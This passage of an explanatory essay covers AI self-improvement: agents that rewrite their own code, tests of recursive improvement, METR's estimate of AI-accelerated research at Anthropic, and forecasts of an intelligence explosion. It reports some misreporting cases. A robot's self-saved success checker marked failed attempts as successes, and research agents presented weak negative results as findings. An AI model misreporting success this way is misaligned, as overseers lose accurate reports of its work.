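A faulty part can do more damage than a missing one, because the system keeps relying on it. In another study that Luo and colleagues review, a simulated robot saved a program for judging whether its attempts had succeeded. The program judged 699 later attempts successful, but 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. In a third study, an agent added to its skills for 123 rounds. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed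 the task it was working towards.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent's program can contain its method for improving itself as well as its skills. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. The idea remained theoretical because in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help.

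*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement for a proof. Its agent can read its own code while it runs and replace any part, including the part that decides what to replace. It then tests the result on practice problems. The agent started out by asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, which scores 28.0% on a mathematics test in several languages. The rewritten agent scored 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for an earlier method in which a fixed agent designs new ones. When the researchers lifted all restrictions, the score rose to 90.6%, mainly because the agent began to call stronger models that others had built, such as GPT-4o.

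The agent's performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 runs, and in 14 it finished worse than it had started. Four runs ended unexpectedly, typically when the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, guarded against bad changes by keeping an archive of working versions of a coding agent. Each round picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version examines its failures on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the modified version can still edit code, it joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

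The underlying models stayed the same, so the gains came from the parts around them. These included a tool that replaces a single piece of text, where the old one replaced the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and selects the best. The parts also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during development. That model solved 19% of the tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one. The archive also helped by keeping two of the final agent's ancestors that had scored lower than the versions they came from. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

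Agents like this accumulate working parts and build on them without losing any, because the parts are not in the weights. According to premise 3, current systems can't do this. But the Darwin Gödel Machine has an advantage that few other systems share. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself, while one that learned to write better poems would not. The system also did not rewrite the human-written step that determines what the agent works on next.

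In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both limits by making the improver part of the code that the system can edit. An improver that works on poems can then still become better at improving. In their experiments, which included reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the system gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance.

### Two tests of recursive improvement

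A fixed procedure can produce better and better agents without any recursion. Luo and colleagues therefore propose two tests. They distinguish the learner, the procedure that trains it, and the improver, which revises that procedure. Suppose a robot keeps dropping things because its reward counts a slipping grip as a success. Correcting the reward is a repair, and the program that writes the correction is the improver.

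The first test is whether knowledge from earlier repairs makes the improver better at handling new failures. Researchers give the updated improver and its earlier version the same new failures, and each writes a training procedure. They then train two identical learners, one with each procedure. The updated improver passes if its learner does better.

The second test is whether the improved improver goes on to improve itself. It revises itself twice from the same records of new repairs, once with the knowledge it has acquired and once without it. To pass, it needs

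result with the knowledge > the larger of (result without the knowledge, result before the revision)

Suppose learners trained by the original improver succeed 50% of the time and those trained by the updated one succeed 60% of the time. The updated improver passes the first test. Suppose it then revises itself, and its learners' success rate rises to 66% with its knowledge and 63% without. It passes the second test because 66% is higher than both 63% and 60%. If the rate were 66% either way, it would still have improved, but not because of what it had learned.

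Few researchers have run these comparisons in full. Some have run weaker versions that keep the original improver unchanged as the control. These can show that changing the improver helps, but not which piece of acquired knowledge made the difference.

| System | Do earlier repairs help with new failures? | Does the improver improve itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks, merged models, Voyager | Fail, because the improver is fixed | Fail, for the same reason |
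| Recursa | Never tested | Never tested |
| Gödel Agent | Never tested | Never tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Never tested | Passes a weaker version |
| Hyperagents | Passes a weaker version | Passes a weaker version |
| Robots | No controlled result | No controlled result |

Recursa and Gödel Agent could in principle pass both tests, because Recursa's learners read their own notes on earlier rounds and Gödel Agent can edit the code that improves it. But nobody has run Recursa with its notes frozen, or Gödel Agent with that code locked, so the gains might have come from extra attempts alone.

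The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes a control in which the original agent made every change. Its early gains soon tapered off, while agents that modified themselves kept improving. Luo and colleagues consider this the closest match they found to the second test, though they caution that the same benchmark was used both to select the changes and to measure the result.

Hyperagents has the broadest evidence. On designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the median score over five runs each was 0.372 when the improver could change itself and 0.213 when it could not. The developers also took improvers that had developed on other tasks, froze them, and applied them to a new task, grading Olympiad-level mathematics. The transferred improvers produced an improvement of 0.630, while the original improver produced none. This resembles the first test, although the improver was writing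 agents, not training procedures. Another system, SpecRSI, comes closer to that test because its original and updated improvers worked on the same material. The updated one gained 6.9 percentage points and the original 5.7.

Other results are weaker. In AIDE², an agent that had improved over many rounds took over improving agents. Its final grade was 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-designed improver, and the system's developers call the comparison inconclusive. In VERSE, an improver that revised itself without testing its changes produced nothing better than its starting version. With tests, it reached 41.05% on unseen programming tasks, compared with 39.20% for a fixed improver, but each was run only once. Self-improvement at this level seems to depend on outside checks as much as learning from reward does.

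Allowing a system to change its improver is also not enough. In the main experiments by Xu and colleagues, the Hyperagents method could edit everything but kept no changes to its improver. When they adapted the method to an existing agent and explicitly invited it to revise its improver, between 20% and 45% of the changes it kept were to the improver. In one game, the adapted method raised the score from 0.751 to 1.326. With the improver fixed, the score still reached 1.207, so about four fifths of the gain did not require changing the improver.

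Even a clear pass on both tests would not show that improvement accelerates. Hyperagents says its results don't establish this, since the underlying model was frozen and people had set the tasks and the evaluation method. When the model is frozen, its ability eventually limits how much an agent can gain by reorganising its tools and notes.

For robots, Luo and colleagues found no controlled result on either test. The nearest candidate, PhysEvo, revises the tools it uses to diagnose its own failures, but nobody has compared it with a version whose diagnostic tools stay fixed. Such comparisons are slow because a robot has to practise to test a change, while a software agent can run a program. The reviewers estimate that running both tests once would require training four robot learners, with about 1,200 practice attempts in total. Evaluating the results and resetting the scene after each attempt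 would take additional time.

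## Can AI speed up AI research without learning continually?

An agent that rewrites its own program eventually runs into the limits of the frozen model underneath it. Developers can remove those limits by training a new model, and the old model can help them do it. This is self-improvement in the third sense, producing a better successor. It is the hardest test for premise 4, the claim that self-improvement requires a system that can set subgoals, pursue goals without ready-made data, and accumulate what it learns.

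### How a fixed model helps to build its successor

One round of the loop might go like this:

1. People choose a target, such as a lower training loss or better programming, and set aside computing power.
2. Copies of the current model write code for possible improvements and test them by training small models.
3. Other copies prepare data, for example by writing filters for web text or problems with automatic checks.
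4. People, with the model's help, decide which changes to include in the full training run.
5. That run produces a successor, which learns from the old data and the new data together.
6. People test the successor. If it is better, copies of it do the work in the next round.

Suppose the copies in step 2 try 1,000 changes and find ten that each get 2% more out of the same computing power. Together, the ten improve efficiency by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If only five still work at full scale, the gain is about 10%. The old model's weights never change, and it may lose track of an experiment as soon as the notes on it leave the input. But the code, data and records of results remain, and the next training run uses them to produce a better set of weights.

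The successor keeps the old skills because it trains on the old data as well as the new. The same method prevented forgetting in the two-weight model. But retraining a leading system is slow and expensive, and a lesson discovered just after one training run can't be included until the next.

Premise 4 is false if "accumulating" means storing new skills in the weights of a running system, because self-improvement in this sense doesn't require that. If skills can also accumulate in files and successors, self-improvement may well require accumulation, but then premise 3 is false, because the loop accumulates skills. The model does need the other two abilities to some extent. It has to set subgoals to get through an experiment, which current agents can do. It also needs evidence about which of two training methods is better, which they can often produce by running programs.

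A sceptic can still object that the company runs the loop, not the AI system, because people choose the target, pay for the chips and decide what to release. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By that standard, the loop began years ago and proved unremarkable. Its importance now depends on how much AI speeds it up and how much of the work still needs people.

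### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

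METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as a programming problem with tests, has a clear standard of success. The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different ones. The table shows progress since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier pace.

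| Basis of the estimate | Multiple | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 | – |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

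The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and suspected a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits the data quite well. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the data include models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

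Factors other than AI's help may explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Those models arrived in the middle of METR's comparison period, so the average for that period may understate the pace already reached by its end. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without its help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

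The public can't check that guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is plausible, since competitors could use a list of what speeds up research. But the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving models and making them safe. The scores METR could publish are also becoming less informative, because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

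*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a summary can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy. The policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July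 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The assessment also partly supports the sceptics. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". The loop was therefore running about twice as fast as before, but people still handled the most important parts.

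### What the companies report

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. ABC News explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. In the same publication, Anthropic has also begun to report how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power.

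Claude would not double the pace of research just by leading a quarter of the work. Suppose researchers divide their time equally among 100 tasks, and Claude takes over 26 of them completely. The researchers finish the other 74 in 74% of the time, so they work about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any larger speed-up has to come from help with the tasks that people still lead, or from experiments that nobody previously had time to run.

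In the second quarter of 2026, programmers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what the increase implies for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and it is a big assumption that the code is as concise, because programs are now so easy to write that there is less reason to keep them short.

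A more direct measure is an internal test in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster training code can be used directly in step 5 of the loop. Reward-trained systems also do best on this sort of task, because success can be measured by timing the code.

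OpenAI has published data on how much its researchers use AI. Patel reports that the top tenth of users went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Researchers probably wouldn't use the agents this much if they were useless, but the figures don't measure how much the agents sped up research. In September, OpenAI also announced an automated "research intern" that works under a person's direction and can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

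In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to guide or add to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

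These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within weeks or the words mean different things. ABC News notes that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for systems that work fully autonomously. Under the broad definition, AI could be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before, for example if each improvement now takes more work and AI does the extra work. The October finding carries more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on measurements. It also suggests that writing most of a company's code doesn't by itself speed up its research, and that Anthropic's result may not hold for the whole industry.

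### Giving an agent a whole research question

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a clear measure of success, or from people who work with AI every day. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do a research project without a clear measure of success or people working with them. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work on their question as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

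This design avoids some problems with earlier tests. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, because nobody has published it. The graders have spent months on the same question, whereas ordinary reviewers may know little about it. Ordinary review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can therefore make a weak system look good by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the ones that are accepted.

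The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments on specialised chips, and internet access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the graders were confident or certain of their verdicts.

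The agents failed mainly in judgement. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets, got negative results, and presented these as findings although they had too little data to support them. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They stopped with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and their papers were too long to submit.

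Judged by the earlier standard for subgoals, the agents set aims that changed what they did next but were poor at dropping aims that had stopped helping. The scaffolding was not clearly to blame. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues, who published in August, also tested older models than METR's assessment covers, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Still, the results are more consistent with METR's than the headlines suggest. In the loop described above, people choose the directions and judge the results while AI does the engineering, which the agents in this study did successfully. An AI company doesn't need its agents to write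 good papers, but it does need them to recognise a badly designed experiment, because it may lose a good idea if an agent rejects it on poor evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues also mention OpenAI's statement in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. The evidence so far supports claims of this kind, in which an AI system makes a real contribution to building another model on a project that people chose.

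### Who defines success?

The AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that this division of labour hides the difficult part. In an exchange that Patel discusses, she argues that before a system can improve its score on a metric, someone has to define one that the system can't game. On this view, most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into exact measures, which takes data and practice environments that people have to make. For example, someone who wants a model to be "a good colleague" has to decide what to measure.

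Patel replies that AI research already has good measures. The loss on text that a model has never seen measures exactly how well pretraining has worked. Other measures don't depend on the training method. Examples are how many open mathematical problems a system can solve, and whether a system trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements found on narrow tasks often apply more generally. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods now help in many other fields.

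In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). But the loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a system that improved only the loss would miss much of what now makes models better.

The proposed test on general relativity has a different weakness. Passing it would be a wonderful demonstration, but a system can't use a measure to improve if every attempt scores zero. The number of open problems solved gives a more gradual signal, but only in a single field. Patel concedes something similar to a reader who sees no such progress at work, saying that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't take over as Patel's video editor.

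Wu is right that measures are hard to define, and that a company needs new ones as its models exhaust the old. This limits the loop less than it may appear to, because one measure can serve for a long time. For example, people have used loss on unseen text to compare language models through many changes of design. Wu's objection is strongest for the abilities that the agents in the Kapoor study lacked. Nobody has an automatic test for good research judgement, and having experts grade projects, as that study did, takes days per project.

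### Will the loop compound?

A loop that doubles the speed of research may not keep accelerating it. That depends on how much each better model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months, and each further one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, the next two improvements take about 14 and 16 months, so progress slows even though the models keep getting better at research. If each new model doubles the speed of research, those two improvements take 9 and just under 7 months.

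Nathan Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which the loop works but friction reduces the gain from every round. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, describes where such friction comes from in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He says each new model catches up with people in some respects, but work then gets held up wherever the model has worse judgement or can't check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive", he says.

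Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to calculate how much AI must already be helping. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training computation and through better methods, and the growth from the two adds up:

total progress = growth in training computation + growth from better methods

Suppose training computation and better methods each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while computation still contributes 1, methods have to contribute 3, three times as much as before. If methods had originally contributed twice as much as computation, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra's range is about 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

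Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

AI speeds up the labour but doesn't supply more chips, so it has to multiply the labour by 4 (2²) to double the rate of progress and by 9 (3²) to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Ten times the labour here means that researchers do everything ten times faster, and hiring ten times as many people wouldn't achieve that. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12.

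That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions. The formula is also an assumption. If it is right, it also implies that a tenfold speed-up of researchers has only doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the contribution of better methods again, from three times the old rate to six, would take 36 times the original labour unless the company also got more computing power for experiments.

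Cotra nevertheless thinks that AI's help could grow fast enough, because better models speed up the researchers who make the next ones. In Cotra's view, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) offers some support, reporting that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz cites another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and approaches full automation by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation extends a curve that has so far covered the tasks easiest to hand over. But recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher Mowshowitz also cites, had expected AI to speed up progress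 this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two forecasters explain why they disagree about compounding. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. They mainly disagree over whether better software alone can keep the loop going. If computing power is fixed and the only new data are synthetic, each generation has to get much more out of the same resources than the last, until progress has multiplied many times over. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect that. In the formula above, the answer depends on details that nobody has measured well. More labour always helps if labour and computing power are equally important,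 but it soon stops helping if researchers can't learn anything from an experiment until it has run on enough chips.

Kokotajlo thinks that if nobody substantially slows AI companies down, they are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. On this view, automated researchers will fairly quickly find ways around the weaknesses that sceptics list, such as the need for so much data. That would reverse the order in premise 4, because a system could improve itself before it could learn continually, and a method for continual learning might be one of the improvements.

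The same possibility came up on the sceptical side of the September discussion. Beren Millidge, who runs the technical side of the AI company Zyphra, was asked what could prevent a world full of superintelligent systems by 2036. He said AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark without ever generalising properly beyond it, while continual learning remained unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, asked instead how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, automated researchers have a lot to discover, but they may need a kind of idea that today's systems rarely produce. Ord's doubt about whether AI can ask good questions would then matter more than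 it does now, while thousands of ordinary improvements are still available.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027, AI systems will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
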